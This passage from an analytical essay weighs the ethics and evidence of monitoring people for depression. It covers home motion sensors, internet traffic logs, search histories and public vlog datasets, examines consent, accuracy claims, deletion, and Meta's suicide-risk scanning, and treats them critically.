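Families rarely force anyone to accept sensors. Wangmo, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, analysed interviews with the same 67 Swiss participants. Relatives said the older person was free to accept or decline, but some hoped an undecided parent would be "reasonable", by which they meant saying yes.

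Wanting to spare a son worry is a good reason to agree to monitoring, and Lahr and colleagues cite evidence that patients will give up some privacy to lighten the load on family carers. It is different if Ada's son tells her that she must accept the sensors or move into a care home. A grim alternative doesn't automatically invalidate consent, or nobody could agree to urgent surgery, but the choice he describes has to be real. He is giving her bad news if she can't live safely at home without a fall alarm, whereas if she can, he is threatening her with a move to get his way.

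The threat is especially hard to defend for depression monitoring. A fall alarm might keep somebody out of a care home, but there is no good evidence that a depression score would. Ada should be able to accept the alarm and refuse the score without risking her home, or her visits if her care agency makes sensors a condition of them. Some of the Swiss carers and older people feared that nurses would use cameras to judge whether a visit was worth making, so Ada also ought to know whether agreeing will mean seeing fewer people.

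An older adult given this ultimatum may not choose what the family expects. Tian and colleagues suggest that some people with growing health needs might choose a nursing home over sensors in their bedroom and bathroom. The evidence for this is thin, because 14 of the 27 older participants already lived in nursing homes or assisted living, and a paid carer, rather than a resident, argued that residents there have less privacy left to lose. Still, the suggestion counts against the assumption that staying at home is worth any amount of surveillance.

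Families also seldom say that they want monitoring to reveal what an older relative chooses not to tell them. *Startup uses motion sensors and AI to tell families* (Schlosser, 2026) profiles a company whose founder, Michael Nassirian, got the idea after his mother-in-law was hurt in a fall and told no one. His worry is understandable, but keeping quiet was her decision, and sensors of this kind would have taken it away from her.

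### People who never agreed

The detectors in Ada's flat record her husband too, so he needs to give his own consent. That gives him a veto over monitoring that might help her, which would be troubling if he were mistreating her. A device that monitors only Ada, such as a wristband, would usually be fairer than overruling him.

Visitors have a weaker claim, because they can leave. One of the Swiss relatives was appalled that the system might record guests. That fear makes more sense for cameras than for motion detectors. Even so, if Ada's sister comes every Thursday at three, the log will show it, though Ada can tell her about the monitoring. Lahr and colleagues want institutions to inform visitors whom the recordings might identify, but advise against signs on the outside of a patient's door, because those could stigmatise the patient.

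Paid carers are in the most difficult position. They can't easily refuse, since the flat is their workplace, and combining anonymous movement data with a rota would show when a named carer arrived and left. One carer told Wangmo and colleagues that being checked in this way was very unpleasant even for somebody who had done nothing wrong. Sensor records could help to expose abuse or clear a carer of a false accusation, but those are reasons to monitor staff openly, under agreed rules, and not as a by-product of estimating a client's mood.

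### Switching it off

Many people would like to be able to pause monitoring. *On the Necessity of Multidisciplinarity in the Development of at-Home Health Monitoring* describes earlier work in which users wanted to pause a smart home at will, for what the researchers called "emotional release". Wall-mounted sensors seldom feel that easy to control. A relative in the Swiss interviews said that you can put a robot away, whereas sensors run around the clock.

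Pausing a sensor can also set off an alarm. People's Daily Online's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) describes a government-funded scheme in Hefei covering more than 600 older people who live alone, most of them 80 or over. If a door sensor detects no activity for more than 24 hours, a community worker gets an alert. That could save the life of someone lying injured on the floor. But under such a rule, a resident who switched the sensor off for a weekend would look the same as one who had collapsed, unless the system was designed to record pauses separately.

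Even then, Ada's son might see "paused" on his phone and ring to ask why. If she has to explain each pause, she isn't really free to pause. One remedy is to switch the system off for everybody at regular hours, so that a gap reveals nothing about her. Another is to let her pause the mood software while the fall alarm keeps running, which most people would find easier to accept than losing both.

If Ada withdraws her consent, the operator still has the data it has already collected. Deleting the raw log is fairly simple, and Lahr and colleagues recommend automatic deletion after a set period. But the depression scores may be stored in a separate file, and the company may have used Ada's data to train its model. Her son will also remember any alert he received. Before Ada agrees, somebody should tell her what can be undone if she withdraws.

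### Does refusing monitoring deny people help?

Strict rules on consent can harm the people they are supposed to protect. Lahr and colleagues describe a hospital patient with advanced dementia who is likely to fall, doesn't notice the danger and can't consent. They recommend an unobtrusive sensor that alerts a nurse when the patient starts to get out of bed. They point out that intensive care units already monitor patients without formal consent, and that excluding people who can't consent from research leaves doctors without good evidence on how to treat them. George Demiris, one of the Philadelphia researchers, says in Scientific American's *How AI-powered ‘smart homes’ could transform care for people with dementia* that technology has shown a lot of potential to improve life for people in cognitive decline.

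This is persuasive for falls because the danger is immediate, a nurse is nearby, and the sensor needs to detect only one thing. Even here, Lahr and colleagues call the evidence of benefit sparse, although preliminary results suggest that sensors could halve the number of falls.

The argument is much weaker for depression. Nobody has to reach the patient within a minute, so there is time to talk to her. The software needs weeks of stored history, and there is little evidence that it detects depression accurately. Lahr and colleagues see no significant harm in storing sensor data for health purposes, but they are writing mainly about hospitals and nursing homes, where they presume that staff won't misuse it. It is harder to presume that of a son who is pressing his mother to move out.

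There are also other ways to find out how she feels. Depp and colleagues note that researchers can adapt self-report for people with cognitive impairment, for example with visual scales, and that carers and clinicians can rate symptoms. Someone who can't answer nine questions about the past fortnight may still be able to mark a point on a line between "sad" and "happy".

While Ada has capacity, her refusal should be final, as Lahr and colleagues also hold for any competent patient. If she loses capacity, someone else's decision could justify a bed or door sensor. A depression score would also need a properly run trial, a proxy who doesn't receive the results, and a promise to stop if she seems to mind. Leaving people like her out of such trials altogether would be a mistake, because doctors would never learn whether the software could help such people.

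## What can internet logs reveal about mood, and who holds them?

Internet logs are harder to notice than the motion detectors on Ada's ceiling, because networks, websites and phones produce them routinely. Nobody has to install anything to monitor Ben. His broadband provider, the sites he uses and his phone already record when he is online and often what he does there. Estimating his mood from those records would be secondary use, meaning use for a purpose other than the one that justified collecting them.

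### What each holder can see

If Ben watches a video at 2 am, his broadband provider can log that his connection received 300 megabytes from a YouTube server. This is traffic metadata, which covers the time, size, source and destination of a transmission but not its content. YouTube records which video he watched. His phone records how long the screen was on, and an app with the right permissions may record what he typed.

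| Log | Who holds it | Does encryption hide it from the holder? | Can the user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic metadata | Broadband provider, employer or university | Mostly not: times and sizes stay readable, and usually addresses too | Seldom |
| Search and viewing history | The platform, such as Google | No: the platform must read a search to answer it | Often, by downloading it |
| Phone usage and typing | The phone, and any app with permission | No: the app records it before encryption | In part, depending on the app |

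Yue, Ware and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic depression prediction using Internet traffic characteristics on smartphones*, point out that metadata stays readable under most encryption in use, including the HTTPS that protects ordinary websites. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the traffic's final destinations from the local network by sending it through another server, but whoever runs that server can log them. The researchers collected their data this way, running a VPN program in the background on each participant's phone and recording the traffic at the server.

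Google's log is the easiest to inspect. Zaman, Zhang and colleagues report in *Individual-level Anxiety Detection and Prediction from Longitudinal YouTube and Google Search Engagement* that Google combines a logged-in user's activity from every device into one history, which the user can export through a service called Takeout. Their participants' histories went back 5.7 years on average. Ben could see what he searched for in an export, but he would still have to work out what someone else could infer from it.

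Phone logs range from harmless-looking counts to private messages. Opoku Asare and colleagues (2021) found that screen use and internet connectivity were the most influential features in their depression models, which reached accuracies of 96% to 98%. These accuracies are much higher than any others in this section, so it would be worth checking for the kind of leakage that inflated accuracy in the wristband study. *Neural sensitivity to peer rejection predicts depressive symptoms and daily mood* used an app that recorded everything adolescents typed in any application, though not what they received. Only the study team could open the stored text, but that was the researchers' choice, and another operator could allow wider access.

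### The Missouri study

The attempt to detect depression from real network records began at the Missouri University of Science and Technology. Raghavendra Kotikalapudi, Sriram Chellappan and colleagues gave the CES-D questionnaire to 216 undergraduates, and with the students' permission the university's IT department supplied a month of campus network records that it already collected for maintenance. They published the results in 2012. About 30% of the students had some depressive symptoms, according to Time's *The Internet Knows You’re Depressed, but Can It Help You?*

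The records came from NetFlow, a Cisco system that summarises each connection without storing its contents. The researchers worked out the type of application from the port number, which tells a computer which program should handle the traffic. Students with symptoms tended to check email compulsively, watch more videos, spend more time on games and chat, and switch rapidly between applications.

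All of these patterns can have innocent explanations. Time noted that rapid switching could reflect poor concentration or efficient work, and that heavy chatting could be a sign of distress or of getting support from friends. The study could not distinguish between these possibilities because the researchers had not looked at content, in order to protect privacy. Chellappan, replying to readers of Missouri S&T's *Internet usage patterns may signify depression* (2012), wrote that the patterns were statistically significant but would not be the same for each individual.

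Kotikalapudi had already tried to classify individuals in a 2011 master's thesis, *A framework for transparent depression classification*. The classifier was about 74% accurate, or about 84% when it also used how far someone had departed from their usual internet activity. If 30% of the students in the thesis had symptoms, as in the published study, then calling everyone "not depressed" would have been right 70% of the time, only slightly less often than the classifier that was 74% accurate.

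Comparing people with themselves made sense, as it did in the Australian smart homes. But the software needs a record of Ben's past to calculate what is usual for him, so the ten-point gain in accuracy comes from keeping more data about him.

### Depression from times, addresses and sizes

Yue and colleagues recruited 79 students at the University of Connecticut. A clinician interviewed each of them and judged 19 to be depressed, so the labels were better than questionnaire scores alone. The students also completed the PHQ-9 every two weeks.

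The researchers kept only the time, size, and source and destination addresses of each packet, the small unit in which data crosses the internet. They then combined packets into one-minute blocks and deleted the originals. A gap of more than a minute ended a session, and the software calculated how long and how often each student was online in the morning, afternoon, evening and small hours.

The researchers also looked up each destination address in a public database and matched the owner's details against a list of keywords. "Facebook" counted as social, for example, and "casino", "poker" and "blackjack" counted as games. The method could therefore reveal that somebody visited gambling sites, even though the team never captured a web page.

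Only 53 students produced enough data to analyse, and 14 of them were depressed. The best F1 scores were 0.71 for the 40 iPhone users and 0.80 for the 13 Android users, only four of whom were depressed. An F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1.

The sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value reported for the iPhone data can't all be correct for the same 150 two-week periods. Of those periods, 44 came from depressed students. With the reported sensitivity of 71% and specificity of 63%, the model would have flagged about 31 of those 44 periods and 39 of the other 106. Fewer than half of the flags would then be correct, but the paper gives a positive predictive value of 71%.

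The validation was otherwise more careful than in the home-sensor studies. The team always tested the model on a student whose data had not been used in training. But for each set of features, the team tried 961 combinations of two model settings and reported the best score on those same students. The score would probably have been lower on new students.

The most believable pattern is about time of day. Among iPhone users, those with higher PHQ-9 scores spent a larger share of their online time at night and a smaller share in the morning. The findings on email conflict. The Missouri students with symptoms used it heavily, whereas in Connecticut higher scores went with less time on email. Students may have moved their conversations to social apps between the two studies, in which case a classifier trained on the first group would have misclassified students in the second. Results for text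 messages are also mixed. Ren and colleagues describe one study in which depressed people sent more texts, another in which more severe depression went with fewer, and several that found no difference.

Network logs can also reveal roughly where somebody is, because a university's Wi-Fi system records which access point a phone uses when it connects. Ware, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale Automatic Depression Screening Using Meta-data from WiFi Infrastructure*, used such records to screen for depression and reported F1 scores of up to 0.85, with tens of participants. Yue and colleagues suggest that a university could capture traffic metadata where its network joins the internet, and analyse it only for people who had chosen to take part. That would make screening very cheap, but the equipment could record everyone, so leaving people out would depend on policy.

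None of this transfers easily to Ada. The students each had their own phone, while her broadband provider sees one household connection that she shares with her husband. Yue and colleagues say that older people may need different features, because researchers may learn little about them from social media, games and study sites.

### What people search for

Search histories contain far more information than metadata does, and people don't write searches for an audience. Zhang, Acharyya and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Individuals with Depressive Disorder from Personal Google Search and YouTube History*, argue that the lack of an audience makes searches more revealing than public posts, which people with mental health difficulties may censor because of stigma. The researchers collected records of nearly two million searches and over a million YouTube videos from 212 volunteers at one American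 college.

The software first used BERT, an early language model, to turn each search and video title into a list of numbers, with similar lists for phrases with similar meanings. It then sorted the searches and videos into ten topics and applied a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which every event temporarily raises the chance of more events. The expected rate of activity on a topic is a baseline plus a contribution from each earlier search or video that fades over time.

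For every pair of topics, the model fitted to one person's history estimates how much activity on one tends to set off activity on the other. For each topic, the researchers divided the total influence it received by the total influence it exerted. A high ratio means the person tends to arrive at the topic from other topics, and a low ratio means the topic tends to lead to other topics. The classifier used only these ten ratios per person.

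The model reached an average F1 of 0.77 and an AUC of 0.81. Using the ten baseline rates instead lowered the AUC to 0.74, so how one interest led to another was more informative than how often someone returned to each. Six months of history worked best, although the average participant had handed over about five years.

These results are respectable for a first attempt, but they come from the best of 600 combinations of settings, and the team did not confirm them on a separate group. The team also set the PHQ-9 cutoff at 15 rather than the usual 10, so it labelled a student who scored 12 as healthy. Even by that stricter standard, 47% of the volunteers were depressed, far more than in an ordinary population. The team says such a system should assist experts "at most" and needs testing outside colleges.

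### When a general-purpose model reads the log

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, may need none of the volunteers, questionnaire scores or purpose-built software that all these projects required. In September 2026, Columbia University Irving Medical Center announced in *Smartphones and Teen Depression* that such models could analyse teenagers' smartphone data and predict depressed moods within days. Isaac Treves, who led the study, points to how quickly AI can analyse what teenagers type. His team is developing an app to nudge those at risk towards more positive thinking.

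A university news item is not enough to judge how accurate the predictions are, and other research on teenagers' text is mixed. In *Measuring activation during behavioral activation therapy* (2025), a language model used short notes written by adolescents in treatment to rate how active they were. Its ratings agreed with a standard questionnaire, and adolescents it rated as more active also visited more places and spent less time at home. But the notes were answers to researchers' prompts, and private messages are harder to interpret.

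*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (2026) shows how hard it is to interpret what people type. A word list designed around teenage language did better than language models given a few examples. Human reviewers judged 14.5% of the suicide-related entries to be genuine statements of current suicidal thoughts and 20.2% to be jokes or exaggeration. Stronger models may do better, and suicidal language isn't the same as depression, but jokes between friends often depend on context that isn't in the keyboard log.

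Even simple word counts of typed text can reveal something about depression risk. *Smartphone language and resting‐state EEG indicators of self‐focused attention* (2025) followed adolescents for a year and found that, among those who had recovered from depression, use of words such as "I" and "me" predicted the risk of another episode. With a language model, an analyst can more easily look for signs of such risk in any text, without first choosing which words to count.

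A general-purpose model removes most of the work for anyone who already holds a log. Zhang and colleagues had to recruit students, interview them and obtain approval from an ethics board before they could train a model. Those steps were slow, but they also gave the board and the students a chance to refuse. With a general-purpose model, a company could take six months of Ben's searches and ask whether he seems depressed.

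Companies aren't the only ones who might ask for this data. A suspicious partner could press Ben to export his Google history, then paste it into a chatbot. Google Takeout is good for transparency, but it puts years of his private life into files that others can make him hand over.

Even a bad purpose-built classifier usually comes with a test that others can criticise. If a chatbot labels Ben as probably depressed, it can give fluent reasons, but there may be no error rate for people like him. Suppose he spends a fortnight preparing a vlog about insomnia and searches for "why can't I sleep", "signs of depression" and interviews with sleep scientists. A language model might infer from the interview searches that he was doing research, or it might instead write a convincing paragraph about his low mood.

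This also weakens any promise not to build a depression detector, because a company could keep that promise and still get an estimate whenever it wanted. Limits on who can read a log, what they can use it to find out and how long it is kept would protect Ben better.

### The dispute of 2012

Chellappan and Kotikalapudi described their findings in the New York Times in 2012 and proposed software that could warn people about worrying patterns in their own internet use or help university counsellors find students in need. They also imagined parents using it to monitor children. They had a serious reason to try, since about 80% of depressed students sought no help in studies cited in Kotikalapudi's thesis.

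The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil-rights organisation, replied that internet logs contain deeply sensitive information that others can keep, analyse and share while the people concerned have no access to it. It warned that people would feel less free online if they knew software was assessing their mental health. It also doubted that an algorithm would be accurate enough, or that a large bureaucracy would treat the people the algorithm flagged well.

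The researchers defended the study by saying they had monitored how students used the internet, not what they read or wrote. Chellappan told readers of the Missouri S&T page that the team had not identified students, captured content or processed IP addresses. The last claim seems to conflict with Yue and colleagues, who list the variety of IP addresses among the study's features. Chellappan agreed that privacy, ethics and false results needed much more work before anyone built such software.

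Because the Missouri records left out content, a thief who stole them could not have read a student's emails, and a counsellor could not have browsed those emails out of curiosity. But if the method works, the records can still reveal a student's mood. As the ACLU pointed out, if usage patterns are enough to reveal facts about mental health, collecting and analysing them can itself be a serious invasion of privacy. The researchers could reply that a 74% accurate guess reveals little about any one student. That is true, but it also weakens the case for building the software.

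The ACLU's objections are much weaker against a program that Ben runs for himself. His own device could store his baseline, show him that he has been online until 4 a.m. every night this month, and send nothing to anybody. He could delete the history or ignore the warning, and no bureaucracy would be involved. The version for counsellors requires someone else to hold identifiable records, and the version for parents gives them a result that a teenager may have good reasons to keep from them.

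The ACLU offered no evidence that monitoring would make people more guarded online, but the effect is plausible. A student who knows that the university screens network traffic for depression might stop looking up symptoms on campus Wi-Fi, or switch to mobile data at night. The screening would then miss some of the students it was meant to find, and might also discourage them from reading about treatment.

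Abandoning the software would not have removed the logs either, since the university was already keeping them to maintain its network. The university could address much of the ACLU's concern by deleting the logs as soon as engineers no longer needed them. But that would make it impossible to calculate the long personal baselines that improved the thesis's results, unless students chose to keep their own logs.

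## Does posting a video in public amount to agreeing to be screened?

Anyone can watch Ben's vlogs, unlike his search history, so a researcher could estimate his mood from them without a sensor in his flat or help from his broadband provider. Several teams have trained depression detectors on videos like his, and the papers on the two best-documented projects don't report asking the people filmed for permission.

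### From a vlog to a label

For *D-vlog*, Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2022) searched YouTube for phrases such as "my depression diary" and "depression episode vlog" to find one group of videos, and "daily vlog" and "haul vlog" to find a comparison group. They downloaded 2,000 videos for each group, all posted between January 2020 and January 2021.

Four college students then went through 1,000 videos each. They discarded anything that didn't show one person talking to a camera, and watched the rest alongside automatic transcripts. If the speaker described current symptoms, such as suicidal thoughts, the student labelled the video as a depression vlog. Speakers who were just having a bad day or had recovered didn't count. The final dataset, D-Vlog, has 961 vlogs by 816 people, about 160 hours in total. The students labelled 555 of them as depression vlogs.

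Once a second, software recorded the positions of 68 landmarks on the speaker's face, while another program measured 25 properties of the sound, such as loudness. A neural network then learned to predict the students' labels from these measurements, without receiving the speaker's words.

*LMVD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did much the same on a larger scale. Its dataset has 1,823 videos (214 hours) from 1,475 people on Sina Weibo, Bilibili, TikTok and YouTube. Ten undergraduates sorted the videos into depressed and non-depressed, and four master's students checked their work. The paper doesn't explain what they looked for. According to its introduction, clinicians made the final decision on each label, but its detailed account of the labelling mentions only the students. *Uncovering Latent Depression Severity for Binary Depression Detection via Advantage-weighting Ranking* (2026) nevertheless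 describes the labels as verified by clinicians. Even if that is right, the clinicians did not examine the people in the videos.

| | D-Vlog | LMVD |
|---|---|---|
| Who assigned the labels | Four college students | Ten undergraduates, checked by four master's students; role of clinicians unclear |
| Clinical assessment of the people filmed | None reported | None reported |
| Contact with the people filmed | None reported | None reported |
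| Ethics review | University review board, with a reference number | None reported |
| What the team shares | Facial and acoustic features | Raw audio and extracted features, but not raw video |
| Accuracy of the team's own model | 65.6% | 76.9% |

The first D-Vlog model was only modestly better than guessing, and it did worse on women than on men. Labeling every video in the collection as depressed would have been right 58% of the time. Yoon and colleagues also tested their model on 38 clinical interviews with people who had completed a version of the PHQ questionnaire. It got 21 right, while a coin toss would get 19 on average. The team presents this as a success because a model trained on other interviews from the same collection did worse, but that model got only one fewer right, 20.

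LMVD's higher figure has a different problem, because a model might pick up differences between platforms without learning anything about depression. About 70% of the collection's TikTok videos are in the depressed group, compared with 40% of its Bilibili videos. Labelling every TikTok and Weibo video depressed and every other video non-depressed, while ignoring faces and voices, would have been right 61% of the time. The platforms also differ in video length, with TikTok clips averaging about two minutes and YouTube videos nearly ten.

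### How newer models reached 98%

Accuracy has since risen sharply. The model in *MMFformer* (Haque, Islam and colleagues, 2026), presented at a 2025 conference, improved on earlier F1 scores by 13.9% on D-Vlog and 7.7% on LMVD. *DepressionAgent* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists 72.6% as the best D-Vlog accuracy among the 2025 models it compares. Its own system reached 95.3% in August 2026, and the system in *InertiaMPDD* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached 98.3% in November. On LMVD the two systems scored 82.6% and 84.0%.

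Both new systems receive a transcript of the speech. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on D-Vlog, using only the transcript gave 89.6% accuracy, while using only the video gave 44.7% and correctly identified none of the depressed speakers. But the D-Vlog students labelled the videos by listening to what people said, so a system that reads the transcript is largely repeating their task. A score of 98% means the system nearly always agrees with the students about whether someone has talked about being depressed.

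To check whether their system was only spotting obvious words, Zhu and colleagues removed every sentence that contained an explicit depression-related term. Accuracy across the full collection fell from 92.4% to 86.9%, so the system uses more than keywords, though the remaining sentences could still describe medication or months off work. These results are good evidence that software can find people who discuss their depression in public, but much weaker evidence that it can detect depression in Ben, who has never mentioned it.

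Ben's vlog about insomnia might still be misread. Psychiatrists who reviewed a sample of DepressionAgent's reasoning found that it had mistaken a complaint about uncomfortable bedding for a lasting sleep problem, and had taken general remarks about suicide risk as descriptions of the speaker's own experience.

DepressionAgent also needed no training on depression data. It prompts Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model that can process video, sound and text. As with search histories, anyone with such a model could already try the same thing on Ben's channel.

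### Do public videos solve the privacy problem?

He and colleagues write that depression data are scarce because of concerns about participants' privacy, and they present LMVD as a way around this. They repeat the reasoning in the journal version of *LMVD* (2025).

Using public videos avoids one part of the privacy concern, which is breach of confidence. Sharing a recorded clinical interview without the patient's permission would betray what they said in confidence. This doesn't apply to vloggers because they have already chosen to speak to strangers.

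One reason people worry about depression data is that a stranger could obtain a file that marks them as depressed, and LMVD, a dataset of public videos, contains 908 recordings with that label. He and colleagues seem to recognise the risk, since they withhold the original videos for privacy reasons. Yet they share the raw audio, in which a coworker could recognise a speaker's voice or hear her say her own name. Using public videos mainly lets researchers avoid the people who would have asked about privacy, such as a hospital's ethics committee or the patient herself.

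### The case for using public posts freely

The argument that researchers don't need Ben's permission has four premises:

1. Ben chose to make his video public.
2. Anyone may watch a public video, form an opinion about the person in it and write that opinion down.
3. A researcher who does this with software is doing the same thing faster.
4. The research doesn't affect Ben, because nobody approaches him or publishes his name.

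US federal rules on research with human subjects lead to a similar result. They generally apply only when researchers interact with people or use information that is both identifiable and private, which a public vlog usually isn't.

Ben chose to publish his video. He knows that strangers watch his channel, and European law has an exception for data that people have manifestly made public. But he published an account of his week, and a depression estimate is new information that he may not have himself. Viewers are also free to form opinions about him, and someone who thinks he looks low does nothing wrong by asking in the comments whether he is all right.

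The weakest part of the argument is the claim that software does the same thing as a viewer, only faster. A viewer's impression of Ben usually fades, and he can correct it if the viewer mentions it. A label in a dataset lasts, other people can copy it, and Ben can't dispute it because he doesn't know it exists. Speed also matters because it lets software screen thousands of channels. No viewer would go through that many and list the people who seemed depressed, and most of those people would want to know why if someone did.

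Whether the research affects Ben depends partly on how well the dataset hides him. Yoon and colleagues write that nobody can identify individuals from the features they share. But the programs that extracted the features are open-source, so someone who had Ben's video could run it through them and look for the matching entry. Fu and colleagues later used the videos still available from D-Vlog's original test set, so they must have been able to match its entries to particular videos, which show the speaker's face.

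### Being seen and being classified

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why public information can still raise a privacy problem. In her view, privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. She describes a flow by who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared.

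When Ben posts a vlog, he sends viewers an account of his week, on the understanding that they can watch it, comment on it and share it. Someone who screens the vlog produces a health estimate and passes it to whoever wants one, without notifying Ben or giving him a chance to reply. Screening therefore changes who sends information about Ben, what it contains, who receives it and on what terms.

Nissenbaum treats such a change as a reason for suspicion, not proof of wrongdoing. She then asks whether the new flow of information serves the people involved and the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. Research that led to better treatment for depressed vloggers might pass this test.

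People can get used to a practice without accepting it. So although platforms already analyse every upload to choose advertisements and recommendations, this does not show that online video has no settled norms to violate, as a critic could argue. Nor does it show that people who post there should expect analysis of any kind. Someone who posts a video about running may expect an advert for running shoes without expecting a judgement about their mental health.

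*MOGAM* (2024) shows that classification can go beyond what people disclose. Its researchers found Korean vloggers who had posted a video about their depression diagnosis, then labelled 642 of their earlier videos "high-risk depression". The vloggers had chosen when to tell their viewers about the diagnosis. That label covers the months or years before they did so, when they may have had symptoms but had no diagnosis.

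The people in D-Vlog's comparison group disclosed even less than those in its depression group. They posted videos about shopping or getting ready to go out, which D-Vlog used as its "non-depressed" examples. Nobody checked whether these people were depressed, and some probably were.

People who speak openly about depression have made more of their condition public, but many have a particular audience in mind. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says on its *Suicide prevention* page that it allows people to discuss suicide and self-injury so that they can share experiences and "seek support from one another". Someone who titles a video "my depression story", one of D-Vlog's search terms, may well be hoping for a reply from a person who has been through the same thing. The students who labelled the videos heard speakers describe suicidal thoughts, but the paper doesn't report that anyone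 contacted those speakers.

The students weren't crisis workers, and some of the videos were probably many months old by then. Still, this doesn't seem like the kind of attention those speakers were asking for. If vloggers come to expect it, some may stop talking about depression in public, and other depressed people would lose the chance to hear from them.

### What the researchers can say in reply

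Yoon and colleagues want to find depressed people on social media early enough for them to get treatment. They argue that laboratory recordings may not show how depressed people normally behave, whereas people make vlogs at home and upload them voluntarily. They also followed a university ethics board's guidance on anonymisation. These are serious reasons, but they cite voluntary uploading as a sign that the behaviour is natural, not as evidence of consent.

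Researchers could add that asking permission would bias the sample, because the people who agreed might differ from those who refused or never answered. It might also hurt someone to learn that a group of students had decided she was depressed.

But a team could invite vloggers without revealing a label by writing to vloggers of all kinds, explaining the study and asking those interested to complete the PHQ-9. For D-Vlog, this would have meant contacting 816 people, which seems manageable for a project whose students had 4,000 videos to go through. Zhang and colleagues got students to agree to share their search histories, which are more private than anything on Ben's channel. A consenting sample of vloggers would be smaller and less representative, but its labels would come from the vloggers' own answers rather than a student's impression of them.

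The need for permission also depends on the study. A team that counts the vlogs mentioning antidepressants and publishes only the total can reasonably go ahead without asking anyone, but a team that labels each speaker and shares the labels should ask. The case for asking is stronger still when the team aims to build a tool for use on the public. He and colleagues name government agencies, hospitals and universities as places that could use theirs.

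When Ben posts a vlog, he agrees that strangers may watch it, talk about it and form their own opinions of him, but he doesn't agree to a mental health assessment. Similarly, a man who walks into a café doesn't agree to be assessed by a psychiatrist at the next table.

### What happens if Ben deletes the video?

If Ben takes down his vlog after a research team has downloaded it, viewers can no longer see it, but the team still has its copy. Anyone the team sent the extracted features to still has those features.

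The *Depression Vlog Dataset Request Form* for D-Vlog asks for a name, an affiliation, an email address and a promise to use the data only for research or education. It doesn't ask recipients to remove the data of people who later delete their videos. The D-Vlog team could email removal notices to recipients, but it would have to keep checking which videos had disappeared.

Deletions affect researchers who return to the original recordings. Zhu and colleagues could get only 885 of D-Vlog's 961 videos, which they attribute to "privacy issues". The original test set had 212 videos. The results that Zhu and colleagues published in August 2026 are consistent with a test set of 190, and those that Fu and colleagues published in November are consistent with one of 175. Some of the missing videos may have failed to download or become unavailable for reasons unrelated to the speaker's wishes. Because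 the test set has shrunk, a score from 2026 doesn't cover the same videos as one from 2022, which gives researchers a reason to prefer permanent copies.

Sharing such data therefore involves a trade-off. If a team distributes only links, Ben can remove himself from future studies by deleting his video, but until then every recipient can see who he is. If it distributes features, he is harder to recognise but has no practical way to withdraw.

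Deleting a video doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it, because during training each video slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the video. That would take a great deal of computing for a large general-purpose model, but should take little for the first D-Vlog model, which was trained on just 647 videos. Anyone who had already downloaded the old model could still use it.

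Removing Ben from the training data wouldn't stop anyone from screening him either. A model trained on other people can still assess any video of his it is given, and DepressionAgent needed no depression dataset at all. Deleting a video protects him best if he does it before anyone copies it.

### Platforms that look for suicide risk

Researchers have to collect videos before they can analyse them, whereas a platform already holds everything its users post. Meta uses software to scan posts and live video on Facebook and Instagram for signs of suicide risk, such as worrying phrases or anxious comments from other people. Staff review what the software finds, along with posts that users report. If they think someone is in immediate danger, they alert the emergency services, who can go and check on the person.

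Meta made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in 2025, according to *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (Meta, 2026). The company is building a similar system for adults' and teenagers' conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. It has also begun to alert parents who use Instagram's supervision tools if a teenager's conversation with the chatbot suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. A person reviews each flagged conversation first, but if the teenager's meaning is unclear, Meta's policy is to tell the parents. *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (Bell, 2026) reports that the company extended a related alert, for repeated searches about self-harm, to Facebook in October 2026.

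The European Union has been the main exception. When Facebook introduced the software, Fortune (2017) reported that the company planned to use it everywhere else and wouldn't discuss the "sensitivities" that kept it out of the EU. Three years later, Instagram's European policy chief, Tara Hopkins, told reporters that there were doubts about whether EU data protection law allowed the technology, because it might be making a judgement about someone's mental health. GDPR.Report (2020) stated that Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Facebook's main privacy regulator in Europe, had "strongly cautioned" the company about an early proposal because of concerns over safeguards.

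As a result, by late 2020 Instagram's software could find such posts in the EU and make them less visible, but Meta (2020) said it could not send them to staff who might get the person help. Staff could still act if another user reported the post, according to The Independent's *Instagram adds new self-harm tools that can automatically detect dangerous content*. Britain got the full system, including referral to staff, in April 2022. In an update to *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe*, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote that the full system was at that point in use everywhere outside the EU. Meta's current description refers only to "many countries" and doesn't list them. The alerts to parents about Instagram searches, however, have reached the EU, according to Digital Watch's *Meta expands AI-powered teen safety protections across its platforms*.

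The partial system seems hard to defend as protection for the user who wrote the post. The software still identifies that user as possibly suicidal, then shows the post to fewer people, so friends who might have answered may not see it. The regulator had good reason to demand safeguards, but hiding the post without offering help looks worse for the user than either the full system or no system.

Scanning for suicide risk is easier to justify than screening for depression. If Ben posts that he is going to kill himself tonight, nobody should need his permission before calling for help. The danger is immediate, a person checks what the software flags, and the purpose is to help Ben. None of this is true of a dataset that labels him as depressed when nobody follows up. Meta still has to scan an enormous number of posts by people in no danger to find the few by people at risk, so whether the scanning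 is justified depends on how well the system works.

There is little public evidence on how well the scanning works. Meta writes that the resulting checks have saved lives, but Meta's descriptions don't show how many people were really at risk, or how many were visited by police because of a song lyric or a joke. The 19,000 referrals also include cases that began with a report from another user, so they don't show what the scanning adds.

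Meta could at least give people more say in who it contacts. Ben could name a friend for its staff to contact when a post is worrying but the danger isn't immediate, and Meta could call the emergency services only when there is no time to ring anyone else.

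## What happens to people the system gets wrong?

A depression monitor can classify most people correctly and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. When few of the people monitored have depression, wrongly flagging even a modest share of the rest produces more false alarms than correct ones.

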